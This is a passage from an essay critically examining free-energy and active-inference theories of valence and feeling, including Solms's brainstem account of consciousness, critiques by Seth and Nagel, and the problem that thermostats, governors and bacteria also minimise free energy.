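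In *Sophisticated Affective Inference* (Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020), a related agent's affective state also changes with the outcomes it imagines. *Born to act* points to evidence that short bursts of dopamine in the brain signal changes in confidence about policies, but *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* notes that the mechanism for updating precision in this way is still unknown. These two papers also describe affective charge as a change in how fast prediction error is falling. This description is closer to Joffily and Coricelli's account of hope and fear than to the formula above, which has no rate and only compares beliefs about policies before and after an observation.

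The formula also leaves out how bad the agent's situation is overall, so the charge measures only how the agent's choice is going. If both scores rise by 100, to 102 and 104, the probabilities and every charge in the table stay the same. An animal choosing between two comfortable burrows could have exactly the same affective charge as one choosing between two ways out of a fire.

### Doing better than expected

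Someone who is making progress can still be unhappy about its pace. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier suggested in 1990 that people feel good when they approach a goal faster than some standard rate, and bad when they approach it more slowly. In terms of free energy, this becomes

valence = −dF/dt − expected rate of decrease

If the burrow animal expects its free energy to fall by 0.5 a minute and it falls by only 0.2, the valence is −0.3, even though the animal is warming up. *How mood tunes prediction* instead treats mood as the expectation itself. On this account, when people say how their day is going, their answer reflects how they expect free energy to change.

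Pattisapu and colleagues compare outcomes instead of rates. The utility of an observation is the logarithm of its preferred probability, and valence is the utility the agent gets minus the utility it expected:

valence = ln p(o|C) − E_q[ln p(o|C)]

They measure arousal separately, by the entropy of the agent's beliefs about hidden states. If the burrow animal stays put, it expects a cold signal with probability 0.385, and its expected utility is −1.18. If no signal comes, its valence is −0.05 + 1.18 = +1.13. If the signal comes, its valence is −3.00 + 1.18, or about −1.81 when calculated from unrounded values. In the warmer place, where it expects a signal with probability 0.23, its valence is lower in both cases, at +0.68 without a signal and −2.27 with one.

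To test these measures, Pattisapu and colleagues simulated an agent searching for a lost object, such as a wallet, across several connected places. An agent that knew where the object was stayed calm. One that was confident but wrong became "angry" when it found the place empty, and "relaxed" when it later found the object, more so than an agent that had started with no idea where it was. If the object was missing and the agent's model didn't allow for that, the agent went back and forth between "anger" and "depression", whereas an agent whose model did allow for it calmed down.

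These patterns are sensible, but the emotion words come from where psychologists usually place them on the two-dimensional grid. Measuring arousal by uncertainty is also questionable, because an animal that is certain a predator is chasing it would be as calm as the agent that knows where its wallet is. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) applies the same grid to simulated drivers and describes positive valence as the result of a prediction that was too pessimistic.

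### Is this just reward?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. This reward prediction error is usually written

δ = r + λV(s′) − V(s)

V is the total future reward the agent expects from a state, s is the old state, s′ is the new one, and λ discounts later rewards. If there is only one step, δ is the reward minus the expected reward.

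Pattisapu and colleagues' valence is therefore a reward prediction error. The preferences can be converted into rewards, with silence worth 2.94 units more than a cold signal. An animal that expects silence with probability 0.615 expects a reward of 0.615 × 2.94 = 1.81 units. Silence then gives an error of 2.94 − 1.81 = +1.13, and a signal gives −1.81, the same numbers as before. Pattisapu and colleagues point out that their valence matches dopamine's role in signalling such errors.

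Affective charge is harder to reduce to reward. Suppose food drops in front of an animal, and this was equally unlikely under both of its policies. The reward prediction error is large, but the animal learns nothing about which policy is better, so the charge is zero. An experiment could give people unexpected gains, only some of which depend on their choices, and ask how they feel after each. If gains unrelated to their choices please people as much as the others, affective charge can't be the whole of valence.

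A reinforcement learning agent with no body can still chase points in a game, so reward alone doesn't explain why anything is good for the agent. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in the 2010s, ties reward to the body. It defines a drive, D, as the distance between the body's internal state, h, and its set point. A reward is a drop in the drive:

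r = D(h_t) − D(h_{t+1})

If the drive is half the squared distance from 38 °C, an animal that warms up from 36 to 37 °C reduces its drive from 2 to 0.5 and gets a reward of 1.5. This looks much like Joffily and Coricelli's valence. But the formula uses the actual temperature and a fixed standard, so the cold animal that merely revises its set point gets no reward, which is an advantage for premise 3.

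Active inference adds an account of how an animal could use such a standard when it can't observe its temperature directly. Expected free energy also already includes the value of information, so finding out something useful can raise an agent's confidence before any reward arrives. But a reinforcement learning agent given a body, hidden states and a bonus for exploration may behave the same way, and Whyte and colleagues accept that the two approaches may in principle be formally equivalent.

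### A bacterium, a toothache and a jackpot

Three cases separate the definitions from one another and from everyday ideas about what is good or bad.

| Definition | Bacterium climbing a sugar gradient | Steady, fully predicted pain | Unexpected jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling free energy | Positive | Neutral | Negative at first |
| Affective charge | None, unless it has policies | Neutral | Depends on what it implies about policies |
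| Faster than the expected rate | Depends on its expected rate | Negative while relief is expected | Negative at first |
| Utility above expected utility | Positive, if it has an expectation | Neutral | Positive |

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so, then tumbles and heads off in a random direction. It compares how much sugar its receptors bind now with how much they bound a few seconds earlier. If the amount has risen, the next tumble comes later, so on average the bacterium moves up the gradient. A modeller can describe it as expecting a sugar concentration of, say, 5 units, with a variance of 1. When the concentration rises from 2 to 3, free energy falls from 4.5 to 2 and the valence is +2.5. This valence corresponds to something real in the cell, because the comparison controls when the bacterium tumbles. Joffily and Coricelli don't require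 an agent to represent its own valence, so nothing in their definition excludes bacteria.

A modeller could calculate an affective charge even for a bacterium, by writing "keep swimming" and "tumble" as two policies and scoring them. Affective charge seems more demanding because it requires policies, and we need not assume that a bacterium compares plans. But the definition excludes the bacterium only if the organism itself has to evaluate the policies, and we can't tell from the formula whether it does.

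Steady pain is a harder case for these theories. A toothache could be equally bad from one minute to the next, and the sufferer could predict it perfectly. Free energy would then be constant, so its rate of change would be zero. The outcome would be as bad as expected, so utility would equal expected utility. The evidence would change no policy's probability, so the charge would also be zero. All three measures imply neutral valence, yet the toothache would be awful. Joffily and Coricelli accept in general that a state can have neutral valence even when surprise is high, but that looks wrong for pain.

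A defender could argue that the body never really expects pain, because evolution has given it a fixed expectation of undamaged tissue, but this explains only why free energy stays high, not why it would keep rising. The account based on expected rates handles lasting pain better, because valence stays at −0.5 if the sufferer keeps expecting relief at 0.5 an hour and gets none. But someone with chronic pain may learn that it won't ease, and the account then predicts that valence returns to zero. People do adapt to some extent, but hardly so much that pain stops bothering them once they give up hope of relief.

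The natural fix is to make valence depend on the current level as well as the change. Homeostatic reinforcement learning already contains both, since the drive stays high during a constant deviation even though the reward is zero. In Pattisapu and colleagues' model, an observation with a preferred probability of 0.05 has a utility of −3.00 however well the agent predicts it. A theory could count this utility as part of valence, but it would be less elegant than one based on a single rate and would depend even more on where the preferences come from.

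The jackpot raises a different problem for the rate-based account of valence. In Joffily and Coricelli's simulation, the slot machine sometimes pays out on only 10% of plays. For an agent that has learned this, the surprise is 0.11 nats for a loss and 2.30 for a win. Leaving aside the update that follows, a win after a run of losses therefore raises free energy and makes valence negative. The agent doesn't prefer a dollar to nothing, so the win differs from a loss only in being rarer.

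Joffily and Coricelli discuss pleasant surprises such as jokes and magic tricks. They suggest that the pleasure comes when the audience gets the joke or works out the trick and surprise falls again. That is plausible for jokes, but a gambler's delight at winning doesn't wait for an explanation. If the model includes a higher level with an expectation of being rich, the win reduces free energy at that level, but that expectation builds in a preference to get the right sign for valence.

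### Whose good is it?

In both Joffily and Coricelli's model and Hesp and colleagues' model, the variable called valence changes how the agent learns or chooses. But a variable can do this without tracking anything good or bad for the agent. Renaming it "confidence" in either model would not change how the equations work.

The search agent has no standard of better or worse beyond the preferences its designers gave it. They made it prefer seeing the object, but they could have given it the opposite preference, which would have made it "happy" in empty rooms and "angry" to find the wallet. Neither version would be better off than the other. A rabbit's preferences can be wrong by a standard independent of them, because a rabbit that expected to visit foxes, in Joffily and Coricelli's example, would soon be dead. Caria and Pezzulo build this standard into their account, in which affect depends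 on models that predict what an action will lead to and whether that will be good or bad for the organism.

Viability is therefore a real difference between an animal's valuation and a number in a simulation, but two problems remain. First, the internal signal doesn't always track survival. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* is drawn even to some chemicals it can't use as food. People who breathe pure nitrogen may pass out without feeling short of breath, because the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, which they are still exhaling. People also enjoy music that does nothing obvious for their survival. Evolution has linked these signals to viability only roughly, through cues that were reliable in the past. So facts about viability can explain why an organism has a valence signal and when that signal goes wrong, but they can't determine its value at each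 moment.

The second problem is that viability doesn't determine which of the formulas is right. A fall in free energy, a rise in confidence and a better-than-expected outcome can all be useful signals, and an animal might have several of them. Some theories use a standard other than viability. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) treats valence as an ongoing inference about whether the agent's model of itself remains coherent. This fits shame or humiliation better than it fits a drop in blood sugar, but a person can have a coherent view of themselves while an undetected illness is killing them.

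Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, go further and deny that predictive processing alone can account for the subjective, evaluative quality of emotion. They propose that valence comes from value judgements that draw on a concept of oneself. If all felt valence arose this way, a newborn without such a concept couldn't find anything painful, which is a serious objection to the proposal. But their criticism of simpler theories is fair, because none of the formulas in this area contains a step from a signal's value to how anything feels.

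Premise 3 is easier to defend in a modest form. Sugar is good for *E. coli*, and the cell contains a signal that usually tracks sugar and guides its behaviour. The same is true of a dog, which has many more such signals. If the dog feels its hunger and the bacterium feels nothing, the difference must come from something else, because some states are better than others for both.

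## From valuation to feeling

According to Solms, a dog differs from a bacterium in that it has many needs, can't act on all of them at once, and often meets situations that neither instinct nor habit has prepared it for. He thinks the dog copes by feeling which need is most pressing and whether things are getting better or worse. If he is right, premise 4 is true, at least for animals with enough competing needs.

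### Solms's argument

Solms and Friston (2018) presented the argument formally in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*. Solms restated it for psychologists in 2019 and then at book length in *The Hidden Spring*. *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021) condenses the book into fifteen points. The argument has five steps.

1. A complex organism has several needs, such as oxygen, water, warmth and sleep. It has to meet each one separately, because plenty of water doesn't make up for a lack of air.
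2. It can't act on all of them at once, so it must rank them, and the right ranking depends on the circumstances.
3. Reflexes and instincts deal with familiar situations. In an unfamiliar one, the organism has to judge from moment to moment whether what it is doing works.
4. It makes this judgement by feeling. Growing uncertainty about meeting the top-ranked need feels bad, and shrinking uncertainty feels good.
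5. The mechanism is the adjustment of precision, mainly by the upper brainstem.

Solms's usual example is a burning building. Breathing is normally automatic, but no reflex determines whether someone in a smoke-filled room should turn left or right. They have to move and notice whether the feeling of suffocation gets stronger or weaker. The ranking of needs is easier to see in an everyday example. A lecturer's bladder fills steadily for an hour, but she may feel the need to urinate only when the lecture ends and she can do something about it.

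The first three steps are plausible biology. Step 4 introduces feeling, and a sceptic can agree that the organism must register how it is doing without agreeing that it must feel it. Solms and Friston also hedge about how the argument applies to simpler organisms. They write that the states of single-celled animals "must entail affect" in their technical sense, but they don't claim that these animals feel as we do.

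### Can an organism add up its needs?

Solms argues for step 1 by describing what could go wrong if needs were added together. If overheating at 8 out of 10 and suffocation at 8 out of 10 were combined into a total need of 16 out of 20, someone in the burning building could reduce the total by avoiding the flames, ignore the lack of air, and die.

This counts against adding needs up, but not against using a single score. Suppose a need of 10 is fatal. One exit leaves someone with overheating at 1 and suffocation at 10, while another leaves both at 6. The totals are 11 and 12, so choosing the lower total means taking the fatal exit. If the score instead adds 1/(10 − need) for each need, it is infinite for the first exit and 0.5 for the second, so choosing the lower score means taking the safe one. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial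 Agent*, concede in a footnote that any organism must finally choose between policies on one criterion, which in their framework is expected free energy. They add that the calculation keeps the needs distinct until then.

Solms thinks that because needs differ in kind, as height differs from weight, they must also feel different, and that this may be how qualia, the felt qualities of experience, evolved. But a spreadsheet can also keep height and weight in separate columns, presumably without feeling anything. The argument explains why thirst and fear should feel different to an animal that feels both, but not why the animal feels either one.

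### Precision as the mechanism

To connect feeling with free energy, Solms and Friston use a simplified formula:

F = ½ (ωe² − ln ω)

Here e is a prediction error and ω is its precision. An organism can lower F by acting on the world, by changing its expectations, or by adjusting the precision according to

dω/dt = ½ (1/ω − e²)

Solms and Friston associate consciousness with this adjustment of precision. Under the rule, precision settles at 1/e², where e is the usual size of the prediction error. That is 4 when predictions are usually off by half a unit and 0.25 when they are usually off by two. Lower precision means more uncertainty, and Solms and Friston call inferred precision "felt uncertainty".

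They assign the job to the reticular activating system, a group of brainstem nuclei that keep the rest of the brain awake. These nuclei release serotonin, noradrenaline and other chemicals that make neurons more or less responsive to prediction errors. The nearby periaqueductal grey, a small region of the midbrain where, according to Solms, all the error signals about needs converge, ranks the needs. Next to it, the superior colliculi contain a rough map of the current opportunities for action.

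The precision rule has an awkward consequence when applied directly to suffocation, because the signal counts less the more a person suffocates. If the error in blood gases grows from 1 unit to 3, precision falls from 1 to one ninth, and the weighted error, ωe, falls from 1 to one third. Solms avoids this result by adding that experience can't override the body's basic expectations, and that losing confidence in a plan means gaining confidence in the error signals that contradict it. Both additions are reasonable, but neither follows from an equation with only one precision term, and Solms calls the equations "broad-brushstroke".

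Seth raises a different problem in *Mixed feelings about a hard problem* (2021), a review of *The Hidden Spring* on his blog, NeuroBanter. Researchers normally use precision to explain attention, which isn't the same as consciousness. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* illustrates the standard use with two photographs of an aeroplane. In the second, the aeroplane has lost an engine and mud is splashed across the picture. The splashes are a strong signal and get high precision, so viewers look at them and don't notice that the engine is missing.

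Solms and Friston had anticipated something like this. They discuss a finding that attending to a striped pattern shortens its afterimage while consciously seeing the pattern lengthens it, and suggest that precision at different levels of the brain's hierarchy could explain both effects. They also identify precision about the inside of the body with affect, precision about the outside world with attention, and precision about movement with motivation. But they describe the precision behind affect and attention as "formally identical", so the formula can't be what makes one of them a feeling, and the difference has to come from what the precision is about.

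### Damasio and Seth

Antonio Damasio, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, connected feeling with survival long before Solms. As Solms tells it, Damasio proposed in 1994 that a feeling registers the state of the body on a biological scale of values, with pleasure when the chances of survival improve and displeasure when they worsen. Damasio at first located the source of feeling mainly in the cortex. He later gave the brainstem a larger role, partly because of work by Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotions in animals.

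Solms presents his theory as a refinement of Damasio's, but they disagree about what feelings register. Damasio thinks they register the condition of the body, and he counts quiet background states such as calm or fatigue as feelings. Solms and Friston think feelings register unmet need, so affect stops when the organism reaches its set point. Damasio's account therefore better explains the steady toothache that was a problem for several formulas for valence, because a damaged tooth remains part of the body's condition however well its owner predicts the pain.

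Seth calls his theory the "beast machine" view, after René Descartes's claim that animals are living machines without rational minds. Seth argues that people are conscious because they are living machines too. In a 2018 paper with Manos Tsakiris, he argued that the brain perceives the inside of the body in order to control it, and has little need to find out exactly what is there. On this view, the predictions it uses for control make up the basic experience of being a self. The brain uses the same predictive machinery to perceive the outside world, and Seth thinks this machinery evolved to keep the body alive and still serves that purpose.

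Solms and colleagues list both Damasio and Seth among the neuroscientists who consider affect the most fundamental form of consciousness. The description fits Damasio but makes Seth sound closer to Solms than he is. The basic experience of being alive that Seth describes need not be clearly pleasant or unpleasant. Solms claims that seeing red becomes conscious only when the viewer feels something about it, but Seth doesn't. In an abstract for a dialogue with Seth, published by the Neuropsychoanalysis Association, Solms describes affective consciousness as a prerequisite for conscious perception and thought.

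Solms and Seth disagree most sharply about the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Solms thinks it has no consciousness of its own but supplies stable images of objects, which become conscious when arousal from the brainstem reaches them. Seth points out that most neuroscientists think the cortex plays a necessary role, and says his own view of the brainstem is closer to the one Damasio developed with Josef Parvizi. In a 2001 paper, Parvizi and Damasio described brainstem nuclei that register the state of the body and regulate cortical activity. They located the simplest kind of consciousness in the relationship between an object and the change it causes in the organism. One can therefore think that the brainstem does much more than switch consciousness on and still doubt that it feels anything by itself.

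### Children born without most of the cortex

Solms relies most on evidence from hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues examined four children with the condition at home and reported in 1999 that all four were conscious. The neuroscientist Björn Merker later joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and spent a week with five of the families. Solms quotes at length Merker's description of children who smiled and laughed, arched their backs and cried, preferred particular toys and tunes, and in some cases worked a switch to start a favourite toy. Some also had absence seizures, brief lapses that their parents recognised.

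These observations show that such children can be much more than awake, and are a good reason to treat the children as able to suffer. They are less clear as evidence about where feeling arises. Merker saved about 1,200 of the messages because they contained informative observations, so they don't show how common the behaviour was. Children with the condition also differ in how much cortex they have left. According to Closer to Truth's *Solms’s Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness*, Watkins and Rees made a similar point in a 2007 commentary on Merker's work and added that responsiveness is an ambiguous sign of awareness.

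Seth accepts Solms's warning against assuming the children are unconscious but thinks it is also a leap to assume they are conscious. Solms replies that doctors ordinarily infer consciousness from responsiveness, so anyone who denies it in a laughing child has to justify the denial. That rule is good for deciding how to treat a child but much less useful for deciding between two theories that both predict the laughter.

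Experiments on animals have the same limitation. Solms describes experiments in which researchers removed rats' cortex soon after birth. The rats groomed, played, swam and mated, and the females raised pups, though with some deficiencies. This rules out the idea that emotional behaviour needs a cortex. But these rats' brainstems developed without a cortex, so they may have taken on functions that an ordinary rat's brainstem doesn't perform alone.

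### Brainstem lesions and stimulation

Damage to a small part of the brainstem can cause coma, whereas the loss of large areas of cortex may remove only particular abilities. Solms, citing a 2016 study by David Fischer and colleagues, gives the size of the critical brainstem region as about two cubic millimetres. He concludes that the brainstem, not the cortex, generates consciousness.

An opponent can accept these facts but compare the brainstem to a television's power supply, which the picture needs but which doesn't produce it. Fischer and colleagues also found that the critical region is connected to two areas of the cortex, in the insula and the anterior cingulate, and that this network was disrupted in patients with disorders of consciousness. Their findings fit a system that includes both brainstem and cortex at least as well as one that doesn't extend beyond the brainstem.

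Solms's works also differ about where the critical region is. Solms and Friston place the smallest coma-causing lesion in the periaqueductal grey, where they think the organism evaluates its needs. Solms, writing alone, places it in or near the parabrachial nuclei, lower down in the pons, in agreement with Fischer and colleagues. The two regions are close together and work together, but the difference matters for the theory because coma after damage to the pons shows only that a person needs the arousal system to be conscious, not that ranking needs makes them conscious.

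The vegetative state is also a problem for the claim that being awake already feels like something. People in this state open their eyes and cycle between sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Solms distinguishes this bare wakefulness from affective arousal, which brings emotional responses and purposeful behaviour. The distinction makes sense, but it means wakefulness alone doesn't imply feeling. Seth adds that activity in cortical networks is the best guide to recovery from coma and the vegetative state. Brain scans have shown that a few patients who appeared vegetative could follow instructions to imagine playing tennis, so a lack of outward responses doesn't prove a lack of awareness.

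Electrical stimulation provides more direct evidence that the brainstem affects how people feel. Closer to Truth describes a patient with Parkinson's disease who fell into profound despair within seconds when doctors stimulated her substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain. The despair lifted shortly after they stopped. Drugs that act on chemicals from the brainstem can also change mood. In a brain-imaging study by Damasio's group, strong emotions went with high activity in the upper brainstem and reduced activity in the cortex. The power supply comparison therefore looks too simple, since the brainstem seems to influence what people feel as well as power the cortex.

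But the patient could report her despair because she had a working cortex, and we can't tell what the same stimulation would have felt like without one. Damasio's Patient B lost the insula on both sides of his brain to an infection, yet he reported and displayed a full range of feelings during 27 years of study. Solms's Patient W lost his prefrontal lobes in adolescence and could still describe his thoughts decades later. These cases are strong evidence against theories that place all feeling in the insula or the prefrontal cortex. But both men still had a substantial amount of cortex, as does everyone who can say what they feel. Children with almost no cortex can't tell us what they feel.

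In global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for thought and action. Lionel Naccache, a neurologist who works on the theory, suggested in 2021 that it could incorporate some of Solms's ideas. This compromise would keep affect important without attributing consciousness to the brainstem alone.

### Regulation that nobody feels

On Solms's account, a need becomes conscious only when automatic regulation can't meet it. He therefore accepts the example of blood pressure, which seems to be a counterexample to any theory that connects feeling with staying alive. The body regulates blood pressure continuously, and it can drift to dangerous levels over years, but most people with high blood pressure feel nothing.

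This reply explains breathing well, since people mostly notice it when something goes wrong. It works less well for blood pressure, which can be dangerously high without anyone noticing. Solms could answer that until recently people could do little about high blood pressure, so natural selection would not have favoured feeling it. This answer would usefully predict that the needs animals feel are the ones their behaviour could have met. But it would explain only which regulated variables are felt, and it assumes that evolution could make any of them felt in the first place.

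Some regulation also continues under general anaesthesia. The heart keeps beating and reflexes still adjust blood pressure, though anaesthetics weaken these reflexes. A patient's temperature may also fall by several degrees before the body reacts. Solms can argue that the automatic part of regulation survives while the flexible adjustment of precision stops. Supporters of cortical theories can point out that anaesthetics also disrupt communication within the cortex. Both explanations fit ordinary anaesthesia, so it doesn't favour either.

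Disorders of breathing are more informative because they can separate a feeling from the behaviour it is supposed to guide. Some children are born with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, in which the brainstem responds poorly to carbon dioxide. They can usually breathe well enough while awake, but they typically feel no air hunger when carbon dioxide builds up. Conversely, in 1990 Robert Banzett and colleagues temporarily paralysed healthy volunteers, kept them breathing on a ventilator, and raised their carbon dioxide. The volunteers felt severe air hunger although they couldn't move. Together these cases connect the feeling much more closely to the regulatory signal than to action. They support Solms's view that this signal is important, but the volunteers had no choice to make, so he has to say that the brain ranks needs and prepares choices even when it can't carry them out.

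### Could the same job be done without feeling?

A machine might rank its needs, track its uncertainty and choose accordingly without experiencing anything. Solms and Friston "readily concede" that conscious feeling isn't the only conceivable way to do this. They compare feeling to walking. Snakes move without legs, but that doesn't make it mysterious that people have them.

The comparison answers a question about evolution, which is why animals use feeling when something else might have worked. The sceptic is asking whether we could tell from a complete description of the mechanism that feeling is present at all. Legs don't raise that question, because anyone who understands how they work can see why they allow walking. Solms and Friston make the problem worse by describing the possible unconscious substitutes for feelings as "precision-weighted prediction errors", since weighting prediction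 errors by precision is central to their own account of how feeling works. If that weighting can happen without consciousness, something else must determine whether feeling is present.

Solms most often replies with his question about unfelt feelings. Unfelt feelings are impossible only because of what "feeling" means. An unseen sighting is impossible for the same reason, but that doesn't show that every process that responds to light involves experience. Solms would have to show that the ranking process is a feeling, using evidence that doesn't already describe it as one. The neuroscientist Heather Berlin made this objection in 2013. Closer to Truth summarises her as arguing that Solms assumes that emotional behaviour without a cortex comes with experience, which is what he needs to show.

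Solms insists that his point isn't semantic, and supports it with evidence from the brainstem. He also argues that if stimulating a structure makes people feel something, and destroying it removes emotional behaviour, it is reasonable to think animals that display the behaviour have the feeling too. This inference is fair and probably his best argument. But it relies on those animals being similar to people, and the argument from competing needs adds little to it.

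Experiments on unconscious emotion count against a stronger version of Solms's claim. In a 2005 study, Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty participants then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after angry ones. The faces had changed how much they wanted the drink, but the participants reported no difference in how they felt. Solms and colleagues now allow that some affective functions need not be conscious, and restrict the claim to feeling itself. With that restriction, the claim that "affect can't happen in the dark" is nearly a tautology, because it covers only conscious affect.

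### Experience without valence

Much of what people see and hear doesn't seem good or bad. Someone waiting for a bus may notice that a wall is grey without caring about it. If affect is the basis of all consciousness, it isn't clear where the affect is in this experience.

Solms can answer that some affect is always present, even when we overlook it. Following Panksepp, he thinks animals have a default drive to explore, which people feel at least as a mild interest in the world. On this view, perception has the form "I feel like this about that". Solms and Friston also predict that perception fades when nothing changes and no uncertainty remains. They cite a 1953 experiment in which objects disappeared from view when their images stayed on the same part of the retina.

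The fading is real, but it fits any theory in which the visual system responds mostly to change, including ones that give no role to affect. The appeal to background interest is harder to test. If someone says that the grey wall doesn't interest them, Solms can always reply that they were still slightly interested, or they wouldn't have noticed it. The person at the bus stop may always feel some interest or mood while seeing grey, but that doesn't show that the feeling makes the greyness conscious. Seth's view has less difficulty here because it allows visual experience to have a character of its own and uses bodily regulation to explain why animals have predictive brains at all.

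### Does the argument reach the hard problem?

Solms and Friston accept that the hard problem is metaphysical, and that if this means science can't solve it, they can offer only a scientific response. A referee objected that they describe consciousness by its function, which is exactly the kind of explanation the hard problem challenges. They replied in a footnote that experience is "less extrinsic" to the function of feeling than to the function of seeing. Solms has sometimes been bolder. In the *Précis* he writes that physical laws can explain why resisting disorder feels like something just as well as they explain other natural things. By 2026 he and his colleagues hoped only to offer "a clue".

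His proposed solution is that brain activity and experience are two appearances of one underlying process, which we see from outside in a brain scan and feel from inside. On this view, the brain doesn't produce experience. He compares brain activity and experience to lightning and thunder, saying that lightning doesn't cause thunder because an electrical discharge causes both. Free energy and precision are supposed to describe the underlying process. This position, dual-aspect monism, is respectable, but it doesn't by itself explain why some processes are felt from inside and most apparently aren't.

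Thomas Nagel, whose description of consciousness Solms uses, thinks the comparison fails. When a listener perceives thunder, there is an event in the sky behind the perception. A pain isn't the perception of some further thing in this way, because the experience itself is what needs explaining. According to Closer to Truth, Nagel also argued in 2021 that an abstract description of function leaves out subjective character, and that matching mechanisms with experiences won't show why a system organised like this must have a point of view.

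Solms and colleagues also argue from swapped experiences. If one person's red looked like another's green, the difference might never affect what either of them did. But someone who felt pleasure where others feel pain would seek out injuries and probably die. So feeling appears tied to function in a way that colour isn't. However, they concede in a footnote that this limits only what an affect can be like if it is conscious, so it doesn't rule out a creature that avoids injury and feels nothing.

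They also report that Nagel accepts that an "affective zombie", a creature with feelings but no consciousness, is logically impossible. This is compatible with his criticism. A creature that feels pain is conscious by definition, but it is still an open question whether a creature with only the functions of pain feels it.

Solms might do better to claim that feeling and the ranking process are identical, as heat in a gas is identical to the motion of its molecules. He suggests something like this when he says that uncertainty "just is" bad for the organism. Nobody asks why heat accompanies molecular motion, because they are the same thing. Physicists accepted the identity because molecular motion explained what heat does, such as melting ice and expanding gases. An account of precision might one day explain everything feeling does in the same way. But Chalmers argues that experience seems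 to involve more than what it does, and we can't tell from the equations or the lesions whether he is wrong. Nagel isn't persuaded that Solms has closed the gap, but he still calls affect the most promising place to start.

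## The generality problem: too many systems minimise free energy

Solms's best evidence concerns people and similar animals, but premise 5 covers systems in general. The generality problem creates a dilemma for that premise.

If minimising free energy is enough for consciousness, then a thermostat is conscious, and perhaps so are two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. In 1665 Christiaan Huygens noticed that such clocks come to swing in time with each other, because each one moves the beam slightly. An observer who sees one pendulum can then tell where the other is, so one could describe each clock as predicting its neighbour, with the beam as the Markov blanket between them. If minimising free energy isn't enough, then some other property separates conscious systems from the rest, and that property explains why they are conscious.

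Calling free-energy minimisation necessary but not sufficient for consciousness doesn't help much, because the condition excludes almost nothing that lasts. Some philosophers are willing to accept very simple minds. In 1996 David Chalmers took seriously the idea that a thermostat has some minimal experience. But neither Solms nor Seth believes that thermostats are conscious, so both need a further condition.

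### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the Watt governor a standard example of control without representations. The governor's spinning balls work the steam valve through a simple linkage, whereas an engineer could have designed a device that measured the engine's speed and the steam pressure, calculated the change needed and adjusted the valve. With arms 30 centimetres long, the balls settle about 34° from the vertical at 60 turns a minute and about 62° at 80. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) argues that even this purely mechanical explanation implicitly treats the balls as representing something. It suggests that people resist this reading mainly because the parts act on one another by force.

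Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, went further and modelled the governor as an active inference agent. They wrote a generative model of the steam engine and derived equations for the governor's "perception" and "action", both of which reduce prediction error.

A simplified version shows how little this requires. Let o be the amount by which the engine exceeds its intended speed, and x the distance of the arms from their normal position. Extra speed pushes the arms out and gravity pulls them back. If friction damps the swinging, then in suitable units

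dx/dt = o − 2x

The same equation describes the burrow animal's estimate of its temperature, measured as a difference from the temperature it expects, with both variances set to 1. The arms settle one unit out when the engine runs two units too fast, just as the animal's estimate settled one degree below the expected temperature when its sensors read two degrees below. One can therefore read the arms' position as a cautious estimate of the engine's speed, and the closing of the valve as an action that makes the expected speed come true.

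Baltieri and his co-authors conclude that the generative model is an observer's description of the governor, not something the governor uses. They point out that virtually any system can be described this way, so predictive processing may explain less about cognition than its supporters hope. They still consider it a useful mathematical tool.

A defender can reply that a brain differs from a governor because it has a model, whereas the governor merely is one. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) draws this distinction and suggests it may bear on imagination, voluntary action and "perhaps even" the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. It also proposes that we are justified in crediting a system with a model if doing so leads to new predictions that we can check. Crediting the governor with a model adds no new predictions,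 because ordinary mechanics already predicts every movement of its arms. A brain can pass the test, for example by responding when an expected sound fails to arrive. This is a good reason to treat brains differently from governors, but it concerns how a system works, and some systems that seem to have models aren't conscious of using them.

### Cells and unconscious processing

A bacterium is a harder case than a governor because it can die, it rebuilds itself, and some conditions really are better for it than others. It therefore satisfies the first three premises in their modest form, so adding viability to free-energy minimisation excludes the governor but not *E. coli*. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, consider it perfectly sensible to say that a bacterium has Bayesian beliefs about its surroundings, encoded by its internal states. Some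 accounts, as Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy note in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, also credit bacteria with cognition because they adjust their activity to their environment, but neither description implies that bacteria have experiences.

The psychologist Arthur Reber thinks that all living cells are sentient. According to *Neurobiological emergentism*, one of his central arguments is that consciousness could not have emerged naturally between bacteria and animals, so it must have been there from the start. The paper instead holds that single cells sense their surroundings without being sentient, and that sensing evolved early and needs no nervous system. Reber's argument assumes that experience can't develop out of something that lacks it, which his opponents deny. But his position is at least consistent. Anyone who rejects it has to say what a dog has that a bacterium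 lacks. Keeping free energy low can't be the difference, because both do it.

The human brain contains counterexamples too. The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Many neuroscientists think that it predicts the sensory consequences of movement and learns from its errors, so active inference describes it about as well as it describes any other part of the brain. Yet people with extensive damage to the cerebellum may move and speak clumsily while still seeing, hearing and feeling. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but she was plainly conscious.

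The cerebellum is a more troubling case for premise 5 than the governor, because it is alive, complicated and plausibly has a model. Insisting that it has experiences its owner can't report would mean that people's reports are no longer evidence about which parts of the brain are conscious. It is simpler to accept that prediction and error correction often happen without experience, as Helmholtz assumed when he called the process unconscious inference.

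### Neurons that learned a game

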